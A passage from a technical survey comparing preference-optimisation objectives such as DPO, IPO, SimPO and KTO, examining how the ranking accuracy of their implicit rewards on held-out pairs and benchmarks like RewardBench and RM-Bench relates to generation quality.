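*Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) shows that DPO, IPO and a log-ratio version of SLiC apply different convex functions to the same gap between log-ratios. This framework changes only the loss, whereas f-DPO keeps the logistic loss and changes the score. Tang, Guo and colleagues also find that the regularisation built into such a loss differs from the KL penalty in RLHF. A loss on a fixed dataset constrains the policy only through the responses in that dataset, while the KL penalty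 covers all the responses the policy generates.

Most of these frameworks assume a pairwise loss. In a 2026 conference paper, Gorbatovski and colleagues add the choice between pairwise and pointwise losses and test it with several scores, including those of AlphaPO and forward KL. They suggest that pointwise losses use some of a model's capacity to shift all of a prompt's scores together, when that capacity could go to pairs the model still ranks wrongly. The algebra shows that such shifts can occur, but training experiments are needed to measure how much harm they do.

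## Held-out accuracy in training experiments

The algebra shows which formulas rank responses the same way on a given model, but not how well a trained model's score ranks pairs left out of training. To measure this, researchers train several models on the same preferences and test them on held-out pairs. Few have compared more than two or three objectives this way. Several have also checked whether the model that ranks better also writes better, and often it does not.

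### SimPO and DPO, each scored by its own formula

Meng and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, each in two set-ups. In the Base set-up, they fine-tuned the pretrained model on UltraChat-200k, a collection of conversations, then trained it on preference pairs from UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4's ratings. In the Instruct set-up, they started from the developer's chat model, had it write five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt, and used a ranking model called PairRM to pick the best and worst as the training pair.

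On held-out pairs, SimPO's score consistently agreed with the labels more often than DPO's. Meng and colleagues show the accuracies in a chart rather than a table, and they take this as a sign that SimPO's reward generalises better. But they scored each model with the formula it was trained with, the average log-probability for SimPO and the log-ratio for DPO, so the difference could come from the policy, the formula or both. Separating the two effects would require scoring both models with both formulas.

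Their check of DPO's training pairs found that the average log-probability reversed almost half of the log-ratio's correct rankings, which allows a rough estimate of its accuracy on those pairs. If the log-ratio ranked 80% of all pairs correctly, for example, the average log-probability ranked a little over 40% correctly from that group, plus some unknown share of the remaining 20%. Its accuracy would then be between about 40% and 60%. The two DPO-trained models that Chen and colleagues scored by average log-probability on other data reached 53% and 54%. Scored by SimPO's formula, then, a DPO-trained model ranks even its training pairs poorly.

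The remaining combination is a SimPO-trained model scored by its log-ratio against the SFT model. If that log-ratio did as well as the average log-probability, SimPO's lead would come from the policy its loss produced. If it did worse, some of the lead would come from information already in the SFT model's probabilities.

### A wider target margin

SimPO's target margin $\gamma$ allows a cleaner experiment, because the formula stays the same while the training changes. Widening the margin kept raising held-out accuracy, but the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose and then fell. The Mistral Base model had a length-controlled win rate of 21.5% with the tuned margin, compared with 16.8% with $\gamma=0$. The gain was smaller for the Instruct model, from 30.9% to 32.1%.

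The form of the loss may explain why accuracy and text quality diverge. A pair with score gap $h$ gets a gradient weight of $\sigma(\gamma-h)$. Raising $\gamma$ from 0 to 1.5 increases the weight of a wrongly ranked pair with $h=-1$ from 0.73 to 0.92, and that of a correctly ranked pair with $h=1$ from 0.27 to 0.62. Most of the added weight therefore goes to pairs that the model already ranks correctly. Widening the score gaps in these pairs may make the ranking more robust on unseen pairs, as wide margins often do for classifiers, which is why Meng and colleagues added a margin. It also changes the policy more. They saw the average log-likelihood of the preferred responses fall as $\gamma$ grew, and they suspect a trade-off between approximating the true reward and keeping the likelihoods well calibrated.

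When both responses in a pair become less likely, other text must become more likely. Gupta and colleagues explain that this is harmless if the probability goes to answers about as good as the preferred one and damaging if it goes to bad ones. Held-out accuracy doesn't distinguish these cases because it is computed only from the two responses in the pair. Gupta and colleagues also say that developers deal with this problem in practice by stopping after a single pass over the data and choosing the learning rate, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ that give the best win rate. A published SimPO model therefore doesn't necessarily have the highest held-out accuracy that the method can produce.

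### DPO, IPO and SLiC on Reddit summaries

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) ran a larger comparison in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using about 92,000 preference pairs. They trained each size with three losses (DPO, IPO and the log-ratio version of SLiC) and seven values of $\beta$, for a total of 63 combinations. GPT-4 Turbo then compared each model's summaries for 256 held-out prompts with those in the dataset.

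DPO, SLiC and IPO all use the log-ratio, so the formula can't explain any difference in accuracy between them. For DPO and SLiC, accuracy had little or no correlation with the win rate. IPO showed a weak positive correlation, but only because larger models did better on both measures. Among IPO models of the same size, the two had no discernible relationship. Training loss predicted the win rate no better than accuracy did.

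Some of this may be noise. With 256 pairs and an accuracy around 65%, the margin of error is about plus or minus six points, and the win rates are just as uncertain. Accuracies that differ by only two or three points would therefore show little correlation with any other measure. Every model was tested on the same pairs, so the differences between models are somewhat more reliable than that margin suggests. Noise can't explain the clear pattern in the win rates, which rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference model.

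Rafailov and colleagues call this fall overoptimisation, borrowing the term from RLHF. They fitted the win rates with a curve that earlier researchers had used for RLHF:

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\rm ref})}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants, and the curve peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$. Its error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence but about the same as that of a quadratic in $d$, so the data support a rise and fall more than this particular formula. With a weak constraint (a low $\beta$), most of the 6.9-billion-parameter models reached their best win rate within the first quarter of a single pass over the data, so repeated exposure to the same pairs can't have caused the early peak.

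IPO was less prone to the problem. At the same $\beta$ it stayed closer to the reference model, and with 6.9 billion parameters it showed little or no overoptimisation. SLiC behaved much like DPO, even though SLiC and IPO, as Rafailov and colleagues wrote them, have the same target margin of $1/\beta$ between the two log-ratios. SLiC's hinge loss is zero once a pair reaches the margin, while IPO's squared loss also penalises pairs that exceed it. This penalty may explain why IPO overoptimised less. IPO's advantage showed in the win rates and the KL divergence, but its accuracy was not more closely linked to quality.

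A fall in the preferred responses' log-ratios turned out to be part of normal training. If the reference model has had SFT on the preferred responses, those responses resemble samples from it, and their average log-ratio is roughly

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\rm ref}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y\mid x)}\right]=-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\rm ref}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

This average can't be positive, and it falls whenever the policy moves away from the reference. In the experiments, the win rate rose as the average began to fall, then dropped once the average passed a certain point. Objectives that keep the preferred response's level up therefore resist a change that at first accompanies improvement, at least when training starts from such an SFT model.

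### Why accuracy misses overoptimisation

Rafailov and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example similar to one in the IPO paper. Of three possible responses, the third never appears in the data. In this version, the first two have contradictory labels. If the reference model gives all three the same probability, the DPO loss is smallest whenever the policy makes the first two equally likely. A policy that splits its probability evenly between them reaches that minimum, and so, in the limit, does one that always produces the third. A test on pairs of the first two responses could not distinguish these policies, however many pairs it used.

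They also trained a small recurrent network on a single preference between two sequences of actions. With each of the three losses, the network put substantial probability on sequences outside the data, often concentrating it on a few. The DPO results varied considerably between repetitions, as expected when many policies fit the data equally well.

For language models they propose an explanation at the level of tokens. DPO implicitly gives each possible next token a value $Q$, and the policy picks tokens with probability proportional to $e^{Q/\beta}$. The value of an unfinished response is then

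$$V=\beta\log\sum_{\text{next tokens}}e^{Q/\beta}$$

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, but the data contain only one or two continuations at each point. Suppose the token in the data has a value of 1, and the network wrongly assigns a value of 2 to a token it never saw there. If these are the only serious candidates, the policy writes the overrated token 73% of the time with $\beta=1$ and 99.995% of the time with $\beta=0.1$. Held-out pairs without that token in that position can't reveal the error. This explanation fits the finding that low values of $\beta$ led to early decline, though Rafailov and colleagues did not measure such token values in their language models.

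The relationship between accuracy and quality may also change during training. Chen and colleagues found that ranking accuracy, measured with the policy's own likelihood, rose with the win rate while the model was close to the reference, but the two became anti-correlated once the model had moved too far from it. A study that tests only final models could therefore find a positive, negative or zero correlation, depending on when training stopped.

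### Ranking well without being able to write

Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) report the most extreme case in *ECHO*. They trained Llama-2-7B on 5,383 lists from a driving task, each with four responses ordered by how severe their physical consequences would be. The loss scored every response by its average log-probability. With two responses instead of four, it would be SimPO without the target margin.

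On 600 unseen lists, the model put the best response first 99.5% of the time and ranked more than 94% of pairs correctly. This held-out accuracy is among the highest in this literature, but 96% of the samples the model generated were degenerate, and nearly all of those repeated the fragment "textt".

Li and colleagues traced the failure to the network's final hidden states, the vectors from which the output layer computes the next token's probability. Training had moved these vectors in one shared direction at every position, for both preferred and rejected responses. In the four collapsing runs they examined, this shift alone lowered both responses' average log-probabilities by 15 to 65 but changed the gap between them by only 0.2 to 2.7. A pairwise loss depends only on the gap, so almost nothing limited the shift. As the shift grew, the output layer assigned an ever higher probability to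 a single token.

Several interventions support this account. Adding the shift to an untrained copy of the model reproduced the collapse, while random shifts of the same size did not. When Li and colleagues controlled the shift during training, the model kept writing normally and had the same held-out accuracy as the collapsed model. The collapse also occurred in 14 of 17 base models, with up to six times the basic amount of training.

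DPO with its usual settings did not collapse, even when trained for three times the basic amount. Its reference model alone does not seem to explain this, since adding one to the per-token loss did not prevent the collapse. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of the gap per token that each loss keeps pushing for. With 80% agreement, responses of 200 tokens and the settings used in the earlier examples, SimPO's ideal gap per token is more than fifteen times DPO's. Full-parameter SimPO did collapse when Li and colleagues trained Llama-2 and Llama-3.1 base models with it for three times the basic amount. It did not collapse when they started from a public SFT checkpoint and followed the official recipe, which agrees with Meng and colleagues' report that properly tuned SimPO stayed stable.

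Li and colleagues then compared 17 runs on UltraFeedback. The better a run ranked held-out responses, the less often two public reward models scored its samples above the base model's. If some of these runs had collapsed or nearly collapsed, they could account for much of the association, so the comparison does not establish that higher accuracy harms the text. It does show that choosing the checkpoint with the highest held-out accuracy could select one that produces some of the worst text.

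### Complete answers and their openings

Another explanation concerns how early in a response its quality is decided. In *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025) cut off both responses in 1,000 UltraFeedback pairs after a given number of tokens. Two language models then completed each opening several times, and an explicit reward model scored the results. Completions of the preferred response's opening scored higher even when the opening was only a few tokens long. The difference grew with longer openings, but at a decreasing rate.

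DPO's log-ratio and SimPO's average both weight every token equally, so the opening has little influence on the score of a long response. Suppose a preferred response has 200 tokens and is better because of its first ten. Training could raise the log-probability of each of the other 190 tokens by 0.05 and leave the first ten unchanged. The log-ratio would rise by 9.5, enough to rank most pairs correctly, but the model would begin its own answers as before and rarely reach the text that training had made more likely.

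Xiao, Chen and colleagues cut both responses in each training pair to the length of the shorter one, to shift attention to the openings. With DPO on the Mistral Base model, this raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 12.9% to 24.7%. Cutting every response in half raised it only to 17.2%. Since equalizing the lengths helped more than halving them, some of the gain probably came from removing length as a cue and not from the emphasis on openings.

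### Pairs from a fixed set and pairs from the model itself

In all these experiments the model learned from responses collected beforehand. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* is the main study of what changes when the model keeps generating new responses during training. Tang and colleagues used the IPO loss on four public datasets covering summaries, helpful and harmless dialogue, and chatbot comparisons. The offline policies learned directly from the response pairs in these datasets. For the online policies, a 770-million-parameter preference model learned from the same pairs and then labelled the responses the policy generated.

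The offline policies classified the fixed training pairs better than the online policies did, but they wrote worse responses. A second test came closer to measuring accuracy on unseen data because it used responses from an online run, which the offline policy had never seen. On these responses, the small preference model was generally much more accurate than the log-ratio of either policy, though its accuracy fell as the online policy moved away from the original data.

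That result doesn't show that an explicit reward model would have as large an advantage, because the preference model takes both responses as input together, whereas a log-ratio scores each response separately. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model scoring one response at a time would make a better-controlled comparison. On the fixed pairs, the preference models reached training accuracies of 70% to 90%, while the offline policies peaked at about 70%.

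The online policy writes better responses than the offline policy but is worse at classification, even though both use the same loss. Tang and colleagues suggest that this is because the online policy's training data keeps changing. When the policy improves slightly on one batch, it generates different responses, and the next batch tests it on those. It never has to remain accurate on a fixed set, so its log-ratios on the old pairs are a poor measure of what it has learned.

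They also tested whether the online policy did better because its data was better or more varied. They saved everything that an online run had generated, shuffled it and trained an offline policy on it. The offline policy came near the online one on the chatbot comparisons, but closed little of the gap on the other three datasets. Shuffling the data slightly did no harm, but the policy got worse when the shuffle was thorough. The gap seems to depend on whether the pairs come from roughly the current policy, which accuracy on a fixed test set doesn't measure.

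### The accuracies side by side

No published experiment seems to have trained models with IPO, KTO, ORPO, SimPO and AlphaPO on the same data and reported the held-out accuracy of each. *IRPO* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares more than ten objectives, including IPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO, but its main results are win rates. The table collects the closest figures available, which are comparable only within a row.

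| Experiment | Pairs | Score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | UltraFeedback, held out | probably average log-probability | base models 60–61%, DPO 63%, two SimPO runs 67% and 73% |
| Yuan and colleagues (RRHF) | Anthropic dialogues | average log-probability | untuned LLaMA 45.1%, RRHF 61.8% |
| Wang, Jiang and colleagues (f-DPO) | Anthropic dialogues | each divergence's own formula | reverse KL (DPO) 67.2%, Jensen-Shannon 66.8%, forward KL 54.3% |
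| Tang and colleagues (IPO) | four datasets, training pairs | log-ratio | offline 60–70%, online just under 50% |

The first row is the closest to a direct comparison of a reference-based and a reference-free objective, and SimPO does better in it. But the row probably doesn't use DPO's own formula. A base model's log-ratio against itself is zero for every response, which would give it an accuracy of 50%. The base model's 60% must therefore come from another score, and Li and colleagues measure the gaps between responses in average log-probability. If they scored the DPO model in the same way, its 63% is little guide to how well its log-ratio would rank the same pairs.

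The starting points also differ. A log-ratio begins at 50%, so any accuracy above that comes from preference training. An average log-probability begins at the pretrained model's accuracy, which was 60% on UltraFeedback in Li and colleagues' runs and 45% on Anthropic's dialogues in Yuan and colleagues' experiment. In one SimPO run that reached 67%, only six or seven points came from preference training. The starting point doesn't matter to someone who just wants a good judge, but it matters a great deal when comparing what models learned from two different losses.

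Unequal tuning distorts the comparison further. In one of Jang and colleagues' set-ups, DPO was tried with three settings and SimPO with eighteen (three values of $\beta$ and six of $\gamma$), which took 6 hours for DPO and 27 for SimPO. Even if every setting were equally good and results varied by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of eighteen runs would beat the average by about 1.8 points and the best of three by about 0.8. SimPO's results also depended strongly on $\gamma$. Researchers usually select the setting with the highest win rate, so the selected model may be less accurate than the best the objective can achieve.

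The labels come from different judges. Humans labeled the Anthropic pairs, GPT-4 rated the UltraFeedback responses (although Xiao, Chen and colleagues describe the pairs as human preferences), PairRM labeled the Instruct pairs, and Tang and colleagues used their own large model. A score trained and tested on the same judge's labels gets credit for reproducing that judge's quirks. Automatic judges can also disagree with each other. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) reports that UltraRM, a reward model trained on UltraFeedback, agreed with GPT-4.1-mini on 69% of 512 prompts. A score that reproduced UltraRM's choices perfectly would therefore get only 69% on those prompts if GPT-4.1-mini supplied the labels.

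Accuracy also gives a near tie the same weight as an obvious choice. Suppose a test set has 50 clear pairs and 50 close ones. A model that gets 45 of the clear pairs and 27 of the close ones right has an accuracy of 72%, while one that gets 40 and 34 right has 74%, despite making twice as many mistakes on the clear pairs. The same study suggests that something similar may explain why one of its DPO variants, which adjusts the target margin to the strength of each preference, wrote worse answers than a related version. The variant may have learned to classify weak and possibly noisy preferences while getting worse at strong ones.

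Finally, the difficulty of the test depends on who wrote the responses. Meng and colleagues pair the best and worst of five answers from the same model. If PairRM's scores follow a normal distribution, these two answers differ in score by about twice as much as two random answers would, so they should be easier to rank. Both also come from the model that training starts from, so they are close to its own style. In the original UltraFeedback pairs, other models wrote the responses, and an average log-probability partly reflects which of those models writes more like the one being tested. The same objective can therefore reach quite different accuracies on the two kinds of pairs, even if the model has learned equally well from both.

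## Public benchmarks: the same models scored with and without the reference

Public benchmarks remove one of these difficulties, because they score every model on the same pairs. The best known for reward models is RewardBench, which Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues introduced in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (2024). RewardBench and the later RM-Bench have both scored DPO-trained models twice, once with the log-ratio and once with the policy's probabilities alone.

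### How RewardBench builds and scores its pairs

RewardBench has 2,985 pairs in four sections. In Chat, the better answer usually comes from a much stronger model, for example GPT-4 Turbo rather than Alpaca 7B. Chat Hard contains closer pairs, and in many of them the rejected answer reads well but addresses a slightly different question. Safety has 490 pairs in which the better response refuses a harmful request and 250 in which it answers a harmless question that sounds alarming. Reasoning pairs 984 correct programs with buggy versions that often differ by only a token or two, and 447 human-written solutions to mathematics problems with wrong ones from a model.

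The benchmark measures ranking accuracy on these pairs, using the log-ratio as the score of a DPO-trained model. The overall result also includes the test sets of four older preference datasets, at half weight.

The log-ratio did badly on those older sets. Among the 20 best open models in the paper, the DPO models reached 48% to 56% there, against 71% to 75% for the explicit reward models. Some explicit models were trained on the training portions of the same datasets, but others, such as the Starling models, were not. The best overall score was 77.4 for a DPO model and 89.0 for an explicit model.

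These entries differ in base model and data as well as in the kind of score, and data alone can change the results a lot. Zephyr-7B-alpha and Zephyr-7B-beta, two DPO models that differ only in how their developers filtered UltraFeedback, scored 74.3 and 61.0 on Safety. Scoring the same model with and without the reference avoids this problem.

### RewardBench without the reference

Lambert and colleagues made that comparison for 14 DPO models. The average over the four sections fell for all of them, by between 4.5 points (Qwen1.5-7B-Chat) and 18.0 points (Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct). The sections behaved very differently:

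| Section | Mean change, in points | Range over the 14 models |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | −0.3 | −16.2 to +35.8 |
| Chat Hard | −20.8 | −30.7 to −9.7 |
| Safety | −28.3 | −48.7 to −9.8 |
| Reasoning | +3.2 | −1.6 to +13.7 |
| Average of the four | −11.6 | −18.0 to −4.5 |

The models' averages ranged from 69.7 to 82.2 with the reference and from 59.6 to 66.8 without it. Removing the reference also changed the ranking, moving Qwen1.5-7B-Chat from eleventh of the 14 to first. The likelihoods of quite different models gave similar results, so most of what made one DPO model a better judge than another was in the log-ratio.

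Accuracy on Reasoning held up without the reference, probably because so many of its pairs are nearly identical programs. The shared tokens before the bug contribute the same amount to both log-probabilities, so the comparison depends on the changed tokens and on how well the rest of the program follows from them. A language model trained on a lot of code tends to assign the bug a low probability. The reference model does too, and the log-ratio subtracts that information. Accuracy on Reasoning rose for 11 of the 14 models when the reference was removed.

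In Safety and Chat Hard, the two responses are worded differently, and common wording gets a higher likelihood whatever its quality. Nous-Hermes-2-Mistral-7B-DPO had the largest fall, 48.7 points on Safety. Its leaderboard score for that section was 82.3, so the fall would leave it with about 34%, although the leaderboard and the 14-model comparison don't match exactly. A judge that always preferred compliance to refusal would also get 34%, since 250 of the 740 pairs reward compliance.

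Lambert and colleagues mention a plain likelihood and length-normalised versions without specifying which one produced the figures. The collapse on Safety suggests an average over tokens, since a summed log-probability would tend to favour refusals, which are usually short. That average is SimPO's formula, applied here to models trained with DPO.

In Chat, removing the reference raised the accuracy of the three Qwen models by 25 to 36 points, while the other 11 models lost between 2 and 16. With the reference, the Qwen models scored only 54% to 62% on these mostly easy pairs. Their documentation describes DPO training but doesn't name the reference model, so the benchmark may have used the wrong one.

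### The wrong reference

Lambert and colleagues tried this deliberately. When they replaced the reference with a similar but different base model, accuracy fell to about the level of random guessing. If $\pi'$ is the wrong reference, the score becomes

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi'(y\mid x)}=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y\mid x)}+\log\frac{\pi_{\rm ref}(y\mid x)}{\pi'(y\mid x)}$$

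The first term on the right is DPO's score. The second is the difference between two models that weren't trained on the preference data, and over a few hundred tokens it can easily be larger than the first. Suppose the true log-ratio is 6 higher for the preferred response, and the two references differ by 20 on the pair. The score gap is then +26 or −14, depending on the direction of that difference, which has little to do with quality.

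Using the wrong reference lowered scores more than using no reference, since the 14 models still averaged at least 59.6 on likelihood alone. The likelihood reflects what a language model has learned about, say, correct code, and subtracting another capable model's likelihood cancels much of it. Anyone who wants to use a released DPO checkpoint as a judge therefore needs to know exactly which model it started from.

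### RM-Bench: subtle errors and controlled style

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, object that when one response comes from a strong model and the other from a weak one, a judge can succeed by recognising the strong model's style. In their benchmark, GPT-4o wrote both responses for nearly four in five prompts. For chat, they prompted it to insert factual errors into its own correct answers, and human annotators checked the results. For mathematics and code, they sampled several answers and kept one correct and one incorrect answer. Only the harmful responses in the safety section come from a different model, an uncensored Llama.

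Each response comes in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Comparing each version of the right answer with each version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. The styles match in three of them ("normal"), the right answer has the more elaborate style in three ("easy"), and the wrong answer does in the other three ("hard"). The overall accuracy is the mean of the accuracies for the three groups.

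Two DPO models reached the top 20, and style affected their scores in opposite ways. Tulu-2-DPO-13B scored 86.9% on the easy comparisons and 37.7% on the hard ones, while SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct scored 57.5% and 69.4%. Overall they scored almost the same, 63.8% and 64.8%, against 70.1% for the best explicit model. Both use the log-ratio, so the formula does not inherently favor elaborate answers.

Liu and colleagues compared DPO models with explicit reward models (sequence classifiers, in their terms) trained on the same data. They used models from the Tulu 2.5 series, whose developers had trained both kinds on each of several preference datasets. The reference model was Tulu-2-13B.

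| Training data | DPO, with reference | Explicit reward model | DPO, without reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic dialogues | 62.1 | 60.1 | 54.4 |
| StackExchange | 59.9 | 56.9 | 53.6 |
| Nectar | 58.8 | 54.1 | 44.6 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 57.5 | 52.2 | 47.8 |

Removing the reference lowered DPO's scores by 6.3 to 14.2 points, and the explicit reward model always scored between DPO with the reference and DPO without it. Liu and colleagues suggest that DPO outscores the explicit model because of the reference. The drop is consistent with that but doesn't establish it, because the explicit model has no reference either and still outscored reference-free DPO.

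The lead also does not hold everywhere. On *RMGAP*, the DPO-trained Tulu 3 8B scored 55.4%, compared with 62.7% for the explicit reward model of the same family. Razin and colleagues found that implicit rewards often generalise worse than explicit ones.

RM-Bench's reference-free score also has a particular weakness. When no reference is available, Liu and colleagues set $\pi_{\rm ref}(y\mid x)=1$ for every response, which leaves the summed log-probability, the score that CPO and SLiC-HF use. This sum strongly favours short responses, and in chat the concise answers average 40 tokens while the detailed ones run to 350 or more. A judge that always chose the shorter response would get every hard comparison right and every easy one wrong. Even if it sorted 60% of the same-style pairs correctly, its overall accuracy would be

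$$\frac{0+60+100}{3}\approx 53\%$$

Some of the drop may therefore come from length rather than from removing the reference. Averaging over tokens might have done better, or it might have failed in the opposite direction.

### What removing a reference after training can show

Both comparisons use only models trained with a reference in the loss. The results show that DPO's score needs its reference, but they are not evidence that SimPO's or ORPO's score is poor, because those losses, unlike DPO's, train the policy's own likelihood to rank the pairs.

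After training, the 50-token and 20-token responses from the earlier example had log-ratios of +10 and −2, and average log-probabilities of −1.2 and −1.1. DPO with $\beta=0.1$ gives this pair a gradient weight of 0.23, less than half its initial weight, because the log-ratios already rank the pair correctly. SimPO with $\beta=2$ and $\gamma=1$ would give the same pair a weight of 0.77 and keep pushing until the order of the averages reversed. Ranking a DPO model's responses by average log-probability therefore tests for an order that DPO training doesn't require.

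The comparisons also lack a baseline, because nobody reports how the SFT models from which these policies started would score on the same pairs by likelihood alone. If they would also average 60 to 67 on RewardBench, then DPO training barely improved how well likelihood picks the preferred response, whereas an average of 50 would mean that training improved it considerably.

### Checkpoints trained with other objectives

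A fair test would score checkpoints trained with SimPO, ORPO or IPO on one of these benchmarks, using each method's own reward formula. No such result seems to have been published for RewardBench, RM-Bench or their successors. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin et al., 2025) tested more than 100 reward models, but the leading ones it lists are explicit reward models and language models prompted to act as judges.

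RewardBench 2 would be an interesting benchmark to try. In most of its sections the judge must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing gets 25%. One section, Ties, has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. The result there depends partly on whether the gap between right and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the right ones, so two formulas that rank responses identically can give different results. Suppose two right answers have average log-probabilities of −0.1 and −0.6 and the best wrong one has −1.2. By SimPO's score (leaving out $\beta$), the right answers are 0.5 apart and the wrong one is 0.6 below the lower of them, so the model passes. ORPO's log-odds are 2.25, 0.20 and −0.84, so the right answers are 2.05 apart, the wrong one is only 1.04 below the lower of them, and the same model fails.

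KTO is the only alternative with benchmark results. Its score is the log-ratio, and RewardBench's script for DPO models also covers KTO. Contextual AI released DPO and KTO versions of seven base models, from 1.4 to 30 billion parameters, under the name Archangel, and the 2024 leaderboard includes both versions of each. The KTO version scored higher for all seven base models, by 0.2 to 5.1 points and by 2.2 on average.

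The result is still weak. Most of the 14 checkpoints scored between 50 and 55, barely better than guessing, and the best, the 30-billion-parameter Llama with KTO, reached 58.9. The biggest gap was for the 13-billion-parameter Llama, where KTO led by 27 points on Reasoning but trailed by 12 on Safety. KTO's lead was steadier on the older preference datasets, where it was also ahead in all seven cases, though never by more than 2.1 points. In theory, KTO's ideal score reveals less than DPO's about how strong a preference is, but accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, and these checkpoints show no loss of accuracy with KTO. A separate KTO model, Eurus-7B-KTO, scored 68.3, but the results include no DPO version to compare it with.

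In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experiment to the missing test for SimPO. They trained three models on UltraFeedback with several objectives, then measured accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback pairs and on two datasets not used in training: Anthropic's dialogues and HelpSteer2, a collection of human-rated answers.

| Starting model | Objective | UltraFeedback | Anthropic dialogues | HelpSteer2 |
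|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | DPO | 80.7 | 55.1 | 66.2 |
| | SimPO | 82.1 | 57.2 | 64.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | DPO | 74.7 | 59.6 | 68.2 |
| | SimPO | 76.2 | 57.0 | 67.2 |
| OLMo-7B-SFT | DPO | 71.1 | 53.3 | 64.1 |
| | SimPO | 60.2 | 55.5 | 53.7 |

For Mistral and Llama, DPO and SimPO score almost the same, averaging 67.4% and 67.3% over the six results. SimPO is slightly ahead on UltraFeedback, which it was trained on, and slightly behind on HelpSteer2. The HelpSteer2 percentages look like fractions of 384 pairs, which would give a margin of error of nearly five points, so the one- and two-point differences there mean little.

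OLMo is different, but Im and colleagues report that SimPO was hard to apply to it. Their best settings used the smallest learning rate, margin and $\beta$ they tried, and the resulting model wrote barely better than the one it started from. The model's accuracy may be low because it had learned so little.

Im and colleagues used a "length-normalized reward" for all the accuracies, but the paper leaves unclear which formula this means for SimPO. Elsewhere they define a normalised reward as the change in log-likelihood per token, which is the log-ratio divided by length. If they used that here, the SimPO models did about as well as DPO's on a score that SimPO never trained, and the experiment doesn't test SimPO's own formula. If they used the plain average log-likelihood per token for SimPO, the experiment compares the two formulas fairly, though on ordinary preference data rather than a benchmark,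 and the reference-free score did about as well as DPO's on two of the three models.

They also tested a penalty that keeps the combined length-normalised probability of the two responses near its reference value. The penalty raised the Llama model's accuracy under DPO from 68.2% to 75.0% on HelpSteer2 and from 74.7% to 77.2% on UltraFeedback, but lowered it slightly on Anthropic's dialogues. (The Mistral figures for DPO with this penalty look misprinted. The 94.28% given for UltraFeedback matches the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 1, and the 81.94% given for Anthropic's dialogues would fit UltraFeedback better.) Adding an SFT term to DPO instead reduced Llama's accuracy to below chance on all three datasets, including 32% on HelpSteer2, and the resulting model wrote far worse than the one it started from.

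Without the penalty, no DPO or SimPO model reached 60% on Anthropic's dialogues, including those that ranked four out of five UltraFeedback pairs correctly. Lambert and colleagues cite an estimate that disagreement among raters limits any judge to between 60% and 70% on such data, but all six models scored below even that range.

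## Controlled tests of what the scores respond to: wording and length

Lin and colleagues reported in 2024 that DPO-style implicit reward models tend to generalise worse than explicit ones, especially on data unlike the training set. To find the cause, Razin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit reward models that differed only in how they compute the score, and then varied the test responses. Benchmarks rarely show which property of a response a score depends on, because they compare finished models that also differ in data, size and recipe.

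### How training on one response changes the score of another

An explicit reward model computes its score from a single hidden vector $h$, the network's internal summary of the prompt and the whole response. Suppose that training adjusts only the output layer and leaves these vectors alone. One update on a preference pair then changes the score of some other response $\bar y$ in proportion to

$$\langle h_{\bar y},\;h_{y_w}-h_{y_l}\rangle$$

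The score rises if the vector of $\bar y$ is closer to that of the preferred response than to that of the rejected one. Language models tend to assign similar vectors to texts with similar meanings, so the score of a paraphrase of the preferred response can rise even if the two share no words.

An implicit reward is a sum over tokens, and so is the effect of an update on it. Let $h_{\bar y,i}$ be the vector from which the model predicts token $i$ of $\bar y$. Raising the log-probability of $y_w$ changes that of $\bar y$ in proportion to

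$$K(\bar y,y_w)=\sum_i\sum_j \rho_{ij}\,\langle h_{\bar y,i},\,h_{y_w,j}\rangle$$

$\rho_{ij}$ is 1 if the two tokens are the same and 0 if they differ, minus each token's probability in the other's context, plus the overlap between the two next-token distributions (the sum over the vocabulary of the products of their probabilities). It is positive for identical tokens and often negative for different tokens that would each be plausible in the other's place.

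Suppose a model about to answer a question gives "yes" a probability of 0.5, "sure" 0.4 and "perhaps" 0.1. The overlap of this distribution with itself (the sum of the squared probabilities) is 0.42. Training on "yes" then has a coefficient of 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.42 = 0.42 for "yes", −0.48 for "sure" and −0.18 for "perhaps". The near-synonym "sure" loses the most because it had the highest probability after "yes".

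The rejected response has the opposite effect. If it is "no" at the same point, the update raises the logit of "yes", lowers that of "no" by the same amount and leaves the other logits unchanged. The log-probabilities of all other tokens then shift equally, so the gap between "sure" and "nope" stays the same. Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this for one-token responses and fixed hidden vectors. In this setting, the log-ratio gives the same score to any two tokens that never appeared as training responses, so its accuracy on such pairs is 50% however long training lasts. An explicit reward model can still rank these tokens correctly if the hidden vectors separate good answers from bad ones.

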